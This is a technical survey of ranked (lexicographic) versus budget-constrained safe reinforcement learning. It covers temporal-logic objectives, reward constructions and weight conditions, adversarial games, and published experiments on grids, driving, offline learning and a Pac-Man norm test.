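Strictly ranked Q-learning fails on the maze of Tercan and Prabhu because it measures "reach the goal" as a discounted sum, which favors the short path across the penalty tile over the detour. Ranking the probability of ever reaching the goal instead fixes this. Both paths reach the goal with certainty, so they tie on the top objective, and the agent takes the detour to avoid the tile. Driving into the wall forever ranks below both paths because it has zero probability of reaching the goal.

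Temporal logic gives designers a language for such yes-or-no objectives, including objectives for runs that never end.

### Two formulas and their automata

Linear temporal logic writes "always" as $\mathsf{G}$ and "eventually" as $\mathsf{F}$. A delivery robot that works without end might have these two objectives:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{red}\quad\text{(never enter the crossing on red)}\qquad\qquad \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\textit{deliver}\quad\text{(deliver again and again)}$$

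The delivery formula requires that every step of the run be followed by another delivery, so the robot must make infinitely many. A robot that makes a million deliveries and then never delivers again fails, but one that delivers at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on succeeds, even though its deliveries become rarer.

Both formulas are omega-regular objectives, which means that a finite automaton can check them on infinite runs. The usual choice is a Büchi automaton, which has a few states, like a rule automaton, and some transitions that the designer marks as accepting. It accepts a run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

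The automaton for "deliver again and again" needs only one state with two loops. A delivery takes the accepting loop, and any other step takes the non-accepting one. The automaton for "never enter the crossing on red" is the rule automaton with the states Intact and Broken, and its only accepting transition is the loop at Intact. A run that never breaks the rule takes that loop forever. After one violation, the automaton stays in Broken forever, where no transition is accepting.

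When temporal logic formulas are ranked from most to least important, the best policy has the lexicographically largest list $(p_1,\dots,p_k)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that a run of the policy satisfies formula $i$.

### How discounting misorders late events

Discounted costs can put policies in the opposite order. Take two policies that act alike for the first 99 steps. The first, Prompt, crosses the road at step 100, with a 1% chance of breaking the rule. The other, Late, waits until step 500, when traffic is heavier and the chance is 5%. Neither takes any other risk, so they satisfy the safety formula with probabilities 0.99 and 0.95. With $\gamma=0.99$, their discounted costs are

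$$\text{Prompt: } 0.01\times 0.99^{100}\approx 0.0037\qquad\qquad \text{Late: } 0.05\times 0.99^{500}\approx 0.0003.$$

An agent that ranks discounted cost first picks Late, which is five times as likely to break the rule. The agent avoids Late only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.996. If Late's chance of breaking the rule were 1.1% instead of 5%, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.9997.

Discounting can also misrank policies for recurring tasks. Suppose one policy delivers every 10 steps but permanently drains the battery after ten deliveries, and another delivers every 20 steps forever. With a reward of 1 per delivery and $\gamma=0.99$, the first policy scores 6.0 and the second scores 4.5.

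Every finite MDP has a discount factor close enough to 1 to avoid such errors, but the designer has to find it without knowing the transition probabilities. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, cite a value that is always sufficient. For an MDP with $n$ states whose transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators up to $M$, it is

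$$1-\frac{1}{(n!)^2\,2^{2n+3}\,M^{2n^2}}.$$

With three states and $M=10$, this differs from 1 by about $5\times10^{-23}$, and a standard 64-bit number rounds it to exactly 1.

### One reward for several formulas

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) turns a ranked list of formulas into one reward signal that ordinary Q-learning can maximize. It extends a method for a single formula from *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018).

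The designer starts with one Büchi automaton per formula. Some automata offer a choice of transitions, and the agent has to choose without knowing the future. For example, with "eventually stay off the road for good", the agent has to declare that it has crossed its last road. The method requires automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that having to choose this way never lowers the best attainable probability of satisfying the formula. Such an automaton exists for every omega-regular objective.

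The agent's new state combines the state of the world, the state of every automaton and a tracker with one bit per formula. A bit switches to 1 when its automaton takes an accepting transition. Whenever at least one bit is 1, the agent may "cash in", which resets all bits to 0. The program builds these combined states only as the agent reaches them, so it never has to list them all.

The tracker supplies memory, which a ranking of discounted rewards doesn't need. For example, a robot that must visit several places repeatedly has to know where to go next. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives*, prove that MDPs have optimal policies for ranked omega-regular objectives, but that these policies need either finite memory or random choices.

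The agent can earn a reward only by cashing in. Each time it does so, the run continues without reward with probability $\zeta$, a number slightly below 1. With probability $1-\zeta$ the run ends, and the agent receives the sum of the weights of all formulas whose bits were 1. The 2021 experiments default to $\zeta=0.99$ and, for two formulas, weights of 10 and 1.

Suppose a robot ranks "never enter the crossing on red" above "deliver again and again" and can satisfy both forever. It cashes in after every delivery, when both bits are 1, and eventually receives 11. The amount depends on whether the robot keeps delivering, not on how often it delivers. A robot that is safe but never delivers receives 10.

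The parameter $\zeta$ introduces an error, because a run that will fail a formula later may end with a payment before it does. Suppose every delivery has at least a 0.010 chance of a violation, as on Long, and treat each delivery as one step. A robot that delivers forever is then certain to break the rule at some point, so its probability of satisfying the safety formula is zero. If it cashes in after each clean delivery, it still receives the safety weight with probability

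$$\frac{0.99\,(1-\zeta)}{1-0.99\,\zeta}.$$

At $\zeta=0.99$ this is about 0.50, and the robot's expected payoff from delivering is $10\times0.50+1\approx 6$. Staying at the depot has a payoff of 10, so the robot stays, as the ranking requires. At $\zeta=0.9$ the probability is about 0.91 and the payoff about 10.1, so the robot delivers, against the ranking. In this respect $\zeta$ acts as a discount on violations, so a late violation counts for less than an early one.

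Hahn and colleagues show that the error never exceeds $(1-\zeta)E$. Here $E$ is the largest expected number of accepting transitions, over all deterministic policies, before a run settles into the part of the environment where it stays. Q-learning also needs a discount factor $\gamma$, which they advise setting much closer to 1 than $\zeta$ is, for example at $1-(1-\zeta)^2$.

### The penalty weight inside the reward

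The agent could also compare the reward probabilities lexicographically, without weights. Hahn and colleagues reject this because $\zeta$ makes those probabilities inexact, and even a tiny error on the top formula would outweigh every real difference on the lower ones. A weighted sum is less sensitive to these errors, but it preserves the ranking only if the weights are far enough apart.

Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest nonzero difference between any two deterministic policies in the probability of satisfying any one formula. The lowest formula gets the weight $f_k=1$, and the others must satisfy

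$$f_i\;\ge\;\Big(1+\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)f_{i+1}.$$

The proof compares two policies at the highest-ranked formula on which they differ. The better policy gains at least $p_{\min}f_i$ there. On all lower formulas together it can lose at most the sum of their weights, because no probability changes by more than 1. The condition makes the gain exceed the loss by at least $p_{\min}$. The error $\varepsilon$ from $\zeta$ must then be small enough that

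$$\varepsilon\sum_i f_i<p_{\min}.$$

These weights are penalty weights. Suppose the robot makes a single delivery and then parks permanently, and it ranks "never enter the crossing on red" above "deliver before noon". Long meets the deadline in half of all runs and Middle in 90%. With a safety weight of 10 and no error, Long scores $9.90+0.50=10.40$ and Middle scores $9.89+0.90=10.79$, so the robot takes the less safe route. Long wins only if the weight is above 400, and the condition requires 1,001. The default weights of 10 and 1 satisfy the condition only when every two policies differ by at least 1/9 on every formula.

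In one respect, these weights are easier to set than a penalty on an ordinary reward, because a formula can never contribute more than its own weight. The designer therefore doesn't need a bound on reward, and a higher delivery fee doesn't require new weights. The designer still needs $p_{\min}$, which depends on transition probabilities that a learning agent doesn't know.

More formulas make the two conditions hard to meet together. With three formulas and $p_{\min}=0.001$, the weights are 1, 1,001 and about a million, so the error must stay below about $10^{-9}$. If $E$ is 100, the bound guarantees this only when $1-\zeta$ is below $10^{-11}$. The suggested $\gamma$ then differs from 1 by $10^{-22}$, so a 64-bit floating-point number can't distinguish it from 1.

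A $\zeta$ close to 1 also slows learning, because the agent has to cash in about $1/(1-\zeta)$ times before it gets a reward. Hahn and colleagues used $\zeta=0.5$ on one of their grids.

### When safety and a recurring task conflict

The 2021 paper's main test is a robot on a grid. When the robot chooses a direction, it moves one or two squares with equal probability, so it can't fully control where it stops. Red squares are dangerous and green ones recharge its battery. On the 4×4 and 5×5 grids, the task is to visit four numbered squares repeatedly. On the 4×7 grid, the robot may choose between two pairs of squares and has to recharge only once.

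| Grid | Objectives, highest rank first | Probabilities under the learned policy, in the same order | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | task, safety, recharging | 1, 0, 1 | 6 s |
| 4×4 | safety, task, recharging | 1, 0, 1 | 2 s |
| 5×5 | task, safety, recharging | 1, 1, 1 | 12 s |
| 4×7 | task, safety, recharging | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 23 s |
| 4×7 | safety, task, recharging | 1, 0.5, 0 | 11 s |

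On the 4×4 grid, every attempt to visit the numbered squares risks landing on a red one. The robot that ranks the task first keeps trying forever, so it is certain to land on a red square eventually, while the robot that ranks safety first never completes the task. The 5×5 grid has enough room for the robot to satisfy all three objectives.

In the 4×7 grid, the robot drives up a column and then tries to cross a narrow gap to the right. Half the time it jumps across and reaches one pair of numbered squares safely. Otherwise it stops in the gap, where every move except pushing against the wall risks a red square. If safety ranks first, the robot pushes against the wall forever, so it completes the task in only half of all runs. If the task ranks first, the robot moves on and lands on a red square half the time, which lowers the probability of safety to $1-0.5\times0.5=0.75$. Safety is already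 violated in those runs, so the robot goes through the danger to recharge, which gives recharging its probability of 0.25.

Hahn and colleagues also tried the 4×7 grid with the task ranked first and safety and recharging weighted equally below it. The robot then heads for the other pair of squares, always satisfying the task and recharging but staying safe in only half of all runs. It chooses this route because the probabilities of meeting the two lower objectives sum to 1.5, compared with 1.0 under the ranked order.

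Other tests covered a simulated computer virus, a drone mission and the seven bridges of Königsberg. In the virus test, the attacker wants to infect one node in a certain order and another node without touching two nodes in between. When the second goal ranks higher, the probability of achieving the first falls from 1 to 0.25. Learning this policy took 192 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for the opposite ranking. The drone problem had more than 730,000 combined states, and the agent took 94 seconds to learn to satisfy both formulas with certainty.

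The learned policies agree with what Hahn and colleagues had worked out for the grids, and they checked the policies with a program that computes exact probabilities from the model. But they tuned the parameters by hand for each problem to shorten training. An engineer without the model can't run this check, and so can't tell whether a weight of 10 was enough. The method also gives no guarantee about violations during learning.

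For the delivery robot, the conflict is more serious than on the 4×7 grid. Each delivery by Long avoids a violation with probability 0.99, so the robot completes 100 deliveries without a violation with probability 0.37 and 500 with probability 0.007. Over infinitely many deliveries, the probability is zero on Long, Middle and Short alike. If the robot may stay at the depot and ranks safety first, it stays there forever. If it ranks the task first, it delivers forever, and all routes tie on the safety formula. A third objective that rewards speed would then make the robot take Short, with 50 violations per 1,000 deliveries instead of 10 on Long.

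The same thing happens when safety ranks first if the robot cannot stay home. Like a cost that counts only the first violation, the formula gives the robot no reason to avoid further violations once the first is certain. A designer can avoid this by treating each delivery as a separate run and ranking the probability of a violation per delivery, which puts Long first again.

### An external reward below a recurring task

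Hahn and colleagues restart the agent's run many times during training. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, develop a method for an agent that learns in one uninterrupted run. It uses the average reward per step in the long run, also called the mean payoff, instead of a discounted sum:

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\;\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}r_t\Big]$$

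With ranked objectives, the agent first maximizes the probability of satisfying a formula. Among the policies that do so, it maximizes the average of an external reward, such as delivery fees. This average gives a late event the same weight as an early one.

The method works only for absolute liveness formulas, meaning those for which adding any finite beginning to a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. "Deliver again and again" qualifies because no finite beginning can violate it. "Never enter the crossing on red" doesn't, because the added beginning could contain a violation. The method therefore can't rank this traffic rule first. The closest formula it can handle is "eventually stop entering the crossing on red", $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{red}$, which allows any finite number of violations.

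Kazemi and colleagues also assume a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from every state to every other. This assumption fails if a bus can wreck the robot. When it holds, an agent that can satisfy the top objective, an absolute-liveness formula, at all can do so with probability 1, because it can recover from any bad start. The best attainable probability is therefore always 0 or 1, so there is no need for a smallest gap $p_{\min}$.

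To rank the external reward below the formula, the method gives the agent two modes:

1. In the collecting mode, the agent receives the external reward as usual. At every step, it switches to the proof mode with a small probability $\beta$.
2. In the proof mode, the agent receives the external reward plus a negative constant $c_1$, large enough that every step pays less than the worst step in the collecting mode.
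3. When the formula's automaton takes an accepting transition, the agent returns to the collecting mode.

The agent thus spends most of its time collecting reward, but occasionally it has to show that it can still make progress on the formula. It can also take a penalty to reset the automaton to its starting state or to leave the proof mode early. These two actions keep every combined state reachable from every other, which the learning algorithm requires.

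The penalty has to be large enough that the agent doesn't incur it repeatedly instead of satisfying the formula. Suppose the external reward lies between 0 and 1, $c_1=-1.1$ and $\beta=0.05$. An agent that resets forever averages at most $0.95$ per step from collecting and incurs the penalty in 5% of its steps. The penalty must be more than 41 for the agent's average reward to fall below $-1.1$, the lowest possible reward in the proof mode. With $\beta=0.001$, it must be about 2,100. The designer can calculate this penalty from the reward range and $\beta$, without knowing the environment. But $\beta$ itself has to be below a threshold that depends on how long the agent needs to find an accepting transition, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

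With a positive $\beta$, the learned policy comes close to the best average reward but doesn't always reach it. Kazemi and colleagues explain why with an example in which the agent earns 1 per step in one place but must visit another again and again. If it stays $k$ steps in the first place between visits to the second, it earns $k/(k+2)$ on average, so it needs $k=198$ to come within 0.01 of the maximum. To reach an average of 1, it must stay longer each time, without limit, and it needs unlimited memory to keep count.

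This example also shows a weakness of "again and again" as a top objective. Suppose the external reward is $-1$ for every violation and the robot may wait at the depot. The robot can then push its average number of violations per step towards zero by delivering less and less often, and still satisfy the delivery formula. An operator who wants regular deliveries needs a formula with a deadline, such as "from some point on, never let more than 100 steps pass without a delivery". This formula belongs to the same class, because the robot may miss the deadline at the start.

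In seven small test problems with 2 to 28 states, the agent satisfied the formula with probability 1, and its average reward was close to the best possible. Training took less than two seconds per problem, but Kazemi and colleagues again tuned the settings by hand. In a more demanding comparison on single formulas, they drew 200 random settings for each method and trained for 10 million steps without restarts. The average-reward method had at least one successful setting on every problem, while two older discounted methods, one of them by Hahn and colleagues, had none on many problems.

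### Ranking against an adversary

An MDP models the behaviour of other road users as random. If somebody is trying to make the robot fail, a stochastic game is a better model. In such a game, the agent and an opponent each control some of the states, and chance decides what happens in the rest. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, rank the agent's objectives in these games, where each objective is to reach a set of states or to avoid one. The value of a game is the lexicographically best list of probabilities of meeting the objectives that the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

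Suppose teenagers at one junction on Middle sometimes stand in front of the robot until the signal turns red. In an MDP, the probability of this is based on how often they did it in the past. In a game, they are treated as an opponent who does it whenever it hurts the robot, so Middle's probability of a violation rises to 1, while Long's stays at 0.010. If the opponent can block the robot on every route, all routes tie at 1, and the choice between them depends on a lower-ranked objective. Hahn and colleagues describe systems designed against an adversary as "theoretically optimal, if over-cautious".

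The natural way to solve such a game is the state-by-state deletion of actions that works for ranked MDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this fails when reaching a target ranks above avoiding something. In their example, the agent stands in a state with three options:

| Option | Probability of reaching the target | Probability of avoiding the forbidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Go back one state, then return | no change | no change |
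| First gamble | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second gamble | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The second gamble is best. But going back is never a mistake in itself, because the agent can return and gamble later, so the deletion step keeps that action. An agent that then considers only the avoidance objective goes back and forth forever, avoiding every forbidden state with certainty but never reaching the target.

The remedy is to require the agent to exhaust its chances on the higher objective. Chatterjee and colleagues define a final set that contains the targets and the states from which the agent can no longer reach them. Their algorithm scores each state in this set by the probability of avoiding the forbidden states from there on. It then finds the policy with the highest expected score among those certain to enter the final set. An agent that keeps going back and forth never enters the final set, so the agent must take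 the second gamble. If entering a target or forbidden state ends the game, the algorithm solves one or two ordinary single-objective games for each objective.

If the game goes on, the agent has to remember which targets it has reached and which forbidden states it has entered. It may also have to visit a less important target first, as in another example from the same paper, where the opponent can trap the agent at the more important one. In the worst case, the algorithm solves a separate game for each of $2^n-1$ combinations of remaining objectives.

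A game with ranked objectives always has a well-defined value, and the agent never needs to randomize. Without a ranking, a game with several objectives can lack such a value, because the result may depend on which player commits to a strategy first. With a fixed number of ranked objectives, deciding whether the agent can guarantee given probabilities of meeting them is in the same complexity class as the problem for a single objective, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm needs the transition probabilities and the opponent's possible moves as input, so an operator has to build a model of the streets first.

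## Experiments comparing ranked and budgeted training

A ranked agent and a budgeted agent normally aim at different policies, so a difference in their results doesn't show which training method works better. Even if both learn perfectly, a strictly ranked delivery robot takes Long, while one with a budget of 0.02 mixes Middle and Short. Qiu and colleagues write that explicitly ordered constraints remain largely unsolved in safe reinforcement learning, and few researchers have tested ranked agents against budgeted ones.

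### Three ranked agents against three constrained ones

Skalse and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind. Their ranked agents were LDQN, which replaces the tables of ranked Q-learning with neural networks, and LA2C and LPPO, the ranked versions of A2C and PPO. All three had to minimize cost first and then maximize reward. The three constrained algorithms each had a different kind of limit:

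| Algorithm | Kind of limit | CartSafe | GridNav | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | expected cost | at most 10 | at most 5 | at most 1 |
| AproPO | expected cost, plus a range for expected reward | at most 10; reward 90–350 | at most 5; reward 90–100 | at most 1; reward 9–10 |
| VaR_AC | cost in at least 95% of runs | under 10 | under 5 | under 1 |

The researchers ran each algorithm ten times in each environment. They concede that the algorithms produce slightly different kinds of policies but consider them similar enough to compare.

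In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart. It earns more reward the higher the pole stands and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. VaR_AC struggled, but the other five algorithms learned fairly safe policies. Of those, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as unconstrained agents, followed by RCPO and AproPO. LA2C and LPPO reduced cost more aggressively and earned the least reward.

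Which agents did better depends on the criterion. LA2C and LPPO did better than RCPO and AproPO under a ranking, where a lower cost outweighs any amount of reward. With a cost budget of 10, staying far below 10 has no value, so the agents that earned more reward did better. RCPO's higher reward may come entirely from the cost it was allowed to incur.

GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. At each step, the agent has a 0.1 chance of moving in a random direction. LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe. Of these four, LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, and RCPO earned little. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

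LDQN may have come closest to what the ranking requires, although most engineers would choose LA2C or LPPO here. If every route to the goal passes near unsafe squares, the random moves make each trip slightly risky, so the safest policy is to stay away from the goal, just as the safety-first robot stays at its depot.

LDQN's tolerance is another possible explanation. In GridNav it was 5% of the best value in each state, so where the lowest attainable cost is close to zero, it may have been too small for reward to affect the choice of action. In that case LDQN failed to recognize ties, whereas the other explanation implies that it found the ranked optimum. Skalse and colleagues also varied LDQN's tolerance from 0 to 1 in CartSafe and found that its performance changed fairly gradually, but LDQN did well in CartSafe anyway, so this doesn't show whether the tolerance was too small in GridNav.

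### Pursuing reward when safety training fails

In the third environment, Intersection, an agent drives a car through a junction with dense traffic. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about the same cost as an agent that acts at random, but still increased its reward. LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward among the constrained and ranked agents, roughly matching the unconstrained ones. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the first objective is too difficult to optimize, ranked agents "fail gracefully" by optimizing the second.

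This is right if nobody could have driven more safely. All policies would then tie on collisions, and reward should decide between them, since giving up on the task would help nobody.

But the experiment doesn't establish that collisions were unavoidable. The six learning algorithms may have failed to reduce them only because the task was too hard for these algorithms with that amount of training. If a car could have waited for a gap in the traffic, the ranked agents pursued reward while their top objective was far from its optimum. An agent can't easily distinguish unavoidable collisions from ones it hasn't learned to avoid. When its cost estimates are equally poor for every action, all the actions pass the filter and the agent chooses by reward, just as it does in a true tie. The car then crashes as often as a random driver but reaches its destination more often.

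The second reading matters more for a traffic rule, because the agents learned to earn reward without learning to avoid violations. A designer who sets a cost budget can at least check whether the trained policy exceeds it and refuse to deploy the policy if it does. Ranking sets no such limit, so the designer needs a separate estimate of the lowest attainable cost to know that training has failed.

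The cost limits in this environment also make the constrained algorithms hard to judge. RCPO's limit, an expected cost of at most 1, permits an average of one collision per run. If a random driver crashes no more than once per run, RCPO met its limit from the start and could mainly optimize reward. VaR_AC's limit was much stricter, because it required a cost under 1, meaning no collisions, in 95% of runs.

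### LexiSafe, a ranking with a budget inside

Yang and colleagues study offline learning, in which the agent learns from logged data and never acts during training. A ranked agent therefore doesn't have to break a rule to learn it, although someone else must already have produced the unsafe examples. Their method, LexiSafe, builds on implicit Q-learning, which estimates values using only actions that appear in the log. Another constraint keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data.

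Each training update has two phases. Let $A^c(s,a)$ be the cost advantage, meaning how much more future cost an action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and $A^r(s,a)$ the same for reward. The policy learns to imitate the logged actions, giving each a weight:

$$\text{cost phase: } e^{-\beta_c A^c(s,a)}\qquad\qquad \text{reward phase: } e^{\beta_r A^r(s,a)-\lambda A^c(s,a)}$$

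The constants $\beta_c$ and $\beta_r$ set how strongly the policy favors better actions. In the first phase, the policy most closely copies actions with low future cost. In the second, it favors actions with high reward, while $\lambda$ discourages those with high cost. The Lagrangian rule adjusts $\lambda$ to hold the estimated cost to a budget $\kappa$.

LexiSafe is therefore a hybrid of ranking and budgeting. As defined, it first finds the policy with the lowest cost, then maximizes reward over all policies with a cost of at most $\kappa$, regardless of the lowest cost found. With $\kappa=0.02$ on the delivery routes, the first step finds Long and the second replaces it with the mixture of Middle and Short. In practice, the cost phase runs again at every update and keeps pulling the policy towards lower cost, so the trained policy may end up between Long and the mixture.

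Yang and colleagues prove that the cost of the policy from the safety phase exceeds $\kappa$ by at most an error that shrinks as the data grows, assuming that the log covers the situations the new policy will meet. The number of logged samples that the proof requires grows like $T^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $T=1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With their default discount factor of 0.995 and an error of 0.1, this is about $10^{11}$ samples before any other factors, so the case for LexiSafe rests on its experiments.

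The LexiSafe experiments use twelve tasks from DSRL, a collection of logged data for safe reinforcement learning. In five of them, simulated robots such as a hopper or a swimmer must move under a safety cost. In the other seven, a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs or circles. Yang and colleagues trained LexiSafe with five random seeds and tested it on 250 runs per task. They divided each cost by the budget $\kappa$, so a value below 1 is within budget.

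They compared it with five other offline methods. BC-Safe imitates only the safe runs in the log, and COptiDICE corrects for the difference between the logged behaviour and the new policy's. CPQ penalizes actions unlike those in the log, and FISOR imposes hard constraints. LSPC-O, by some of the same researchers, infers safety constraints from the data and then maximizes reward within them. The averages below come from the twelve individual results, because the published averages for BC-Safe don't match its individual results.

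| Method | Average reward | Average cost (budget = 1) | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 | 12 of 12 |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 | 12 of 12 |
| BC-Safe | 0.61 | 0.70 | 9 of 12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.52 | 2.45 | 4 of 12 |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 | 12 of 12 |
| CPQ | 0.16 | 0.93 | 7 of 12 |

LexiSafe did best by the standard that Yang and colleagues chose. It stayed within the budget on every task and earned the highest average reward. Yang and colleagues state that once the cost is below 1, its exact size doesn't matter for feasibility.

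Ranking safety above reward would put the three methods that always met the budget in the opposite order. FISOR had a lower cost than LexiSafe on all twelve tasks. On ten of them, at least one method had a cost that rounds to zero, so nearly all of LexiSafe's cost there was avoidable. FISOR's lower cost doesn't make it the better choice in practice. On the swimmer task, it had zero cost but a reward of −0.04, while LexiSafe earned a reward of 0.51 with a cost of 0.92, close to the limit.

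In some tasks LexiSafe had a higher cost than LSPC-O without earning more reward. On the simulated cheetah, both earned a reward of 0.97, but LexiSafe's cost was 0.69 and LSPC-O's was 0.10. On the circling car, LexiSafe earned 0.71 at a cost of 0.58, while LSPC-O earned 0.72 at a cost of 0.04. A budget allows this because it does not favor lower cost among policies that stay within it, as with the Short and Park routes.

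### Ranked costs against a weighted sum

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of LexiSafe with several ranked costs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They tried two rankings, one with crashes above speeding and one with speeding above crashes, and put reward last in both. Under each ranking, the agent first brought the top cost within its limit, then the second, and then raised its reward while keeping both costs within their limits.

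For comparison, they used implicit Q-learning to train an agent to maximize a single score, the reward minus weighted costs. They fixed the weight on speeding at 1 and tried weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 on crashes. No setting produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight on crashes did not reliably reduce them.

This is evidence that sequential training is easier to tune than a weighted sum, at least on this dataset. It is weaker evidence about ranking, for two reasons. First, in theory, some fixed weight makes the safest policy optimal in any finite environment, so a failure at 5,000 could come from the learning method. Implicit Q-learning weights logged actions exponentially by their advantage, so with penalties in the thousands, a few actions may receive almost all the weight, leaving the policy very little data to learn from. Second, the agent met both limits under either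 order. A test of priority needs limits that no policy can meet together, like the collision and red-light budgets on the delivery routes, so that the agent has to miss the lower-ranked limit to meet the higher one.

### Pac-Man under a norm

Neufeld tested ranked learning against a weighted sum in a small version of Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a 5×3 grid with 11 food pellets and one ghost. Eating all the food earns 500 points, and being caught loses 500. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 points. The norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. Neufeld's theorem prover applies these rules, and the agent receives a penalty for each forbidden action.

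The ranked agent used thresholded Q-learning with the threshold at zero violations. Penalties are never positive, so clipping at zero has no effect and the ranking is strict. Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best, since doubling every penalty leaves the order of the policies unchanged. The weighted agent added the reward and penalty values with a fixed weight. Each agent trained on 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

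| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ranked | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Weighted sum | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| No norm, with a filter during play | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Ranked or weighted, with a filter during play | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The ranked and weighted agents learned the same policy, as the theory predicts when full compliance is possible and the weight is large enough. They ate about a sixth as many ghosts as the agent without the norm and won more often.

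The ranked agents still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With a filter, a separate program that removes forbidden actions during play, the same agents ate only one, which they ran into as they ate the power pellet. A strict ranking should therefore have avoided the other 141. The agents may have eaten them because they had too little experience of some situations. If the table of violations starts at zero, an untried action looks perfectly safe and passes the ranking.

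With the filter alone, the agent won fewer than half its games, because it had trained without the norm and learned a strategy that the filter then blocked. Neufeld compares this to a car that plans a route through private land and has to turn back at the gate. The best result came from using ranked or weighted training to choose good plans and a filter to catch the remaining violations.

The weighted and ranked agents behaved differently in a larger maze with two ghosts, where each approximated its values with a weighted sum of a few features instead of a table. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game, compared with 1.669 for the agent without the norm. The ranked agent stayed where it started because it had no chance of breaking the norm there.

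Staying put ranks higher because it causes no violations, while the other policy causes about 34 per 1,000 games. In this maze, Pac-Man can get trapped between two edible ghosts and be forced to eat one, so moving at all may carry some risk. A threshold slightly below zero might get Pac-Man moving, but the designer would have to choose how much risk to allow. Setting the weight in the weighted agent involves the same choice, but less explicitly.

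### Ranked norms as computed weights

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) keep the ranking but train with an ordinary weighted reward in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, where MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The designer ranks the norms, and a program searches the environment for the smallest weights that make the ranked policy optimal.

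The test environment is a small map on which a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The top-ranked norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to avoid areas with bandits. When only the second norm applied, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. When both applied, it went through the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid but stayed out of another that led to more resources.

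The computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger. The lower-ranked norm had the larger weight, so the weights don't show which norm has priority. The merchant probably needs a smaller penalty to make it go to the market because it also earns a reward for selling there, whereas danger lies on the way to extra resources.

The search took about two and a half hours on one processor core for this small map, and Neufeld and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding. They illustrate the results with the merchant's paths, which show that a ranking can produce sensible priorities in one known environment. They don't compare these paths with a budgeted agent's.

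### A comparison with a known optimum

In most of these tests, the best attainable result was unknown. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) comes closer to establishing it. In its simulation, a vehicle must reach its goal at low cost while the probability of an unsafe run stays below a limit. For a vehicle moving in two dimensions, dynamic programming can compute a policy from a model of the environment. The paper compares this policy with a reinforcement-learning agent that first learns the safest policy it can, then moves towards the permitted balance of cost and safety.

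The learning agent and dynamic programming chose broadly similar routes, but dynamic programming did better in all environments except the simplest. The proposed explanation is that the learning agent started from the safest policy and stayed too cautious. This caution is a flaw if the agent has a limit, because it leaves part of its allowance unused, but not if safety takes strict precedence, because the agent should then never move away from the safest policy. Dynamic programming is infeasible in high-dimensional problems, so this comparison is possible only in small ones.

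### What a fair comparison would fix

To find out which method trains agents better, researchers should first give both the same target by setting the budget to the lowest attainable cost, $d^*$, plus the ranked agent's slack. Any gap between the trained agents then comes from the training.

This requires an estimate of $d^*$. In a small environment, dynamic programming gives the exact value. In a larger one, researchers can train several agents on cost alone and use the lowest cost any of them reaches, which can only overestimate the minimum. Doing this in Intersection might have shown whether the collisions were avoidable. Researchers should also specify whether the agent may do nothing. In GridNav and the larger Pac-Man maze, an agent that ignored the task had the best safety record, so the outcome of the comparison depended on whether that was allowed, which nobody had specified.

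Researchers should also report safety on the same scale for every method. The experiments report average cost, cost as a share of the budget or ghosts per game, and none of these gives the share of runs with at least one violation. Researchers can count that share without discounting, whatever signal the agent trained on. They also need enough test runs. If 250 independent runs include no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, which is more than the 1% on Long. If the 250 runs come from only five trained agents, the uncertainty is greater, because one bad training run can affect fifty of them.

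Papers should also report tolerances as the extra violations they permit, because readers can't tell from a tolerance of "5% of the best value" in each state how many extra collisions the agent may cause. Researchers can train the budgeted agent at several budgets as well. Shakerinava and colleagues plot the available policies by risk and by cost to the agent and mark the points that a budget, a penalty and a ranking would select. The same plot for trained agents would show whether a ranked agent reaches a level of safety that the budgeted agents don't, or reaches the same level with more reward.

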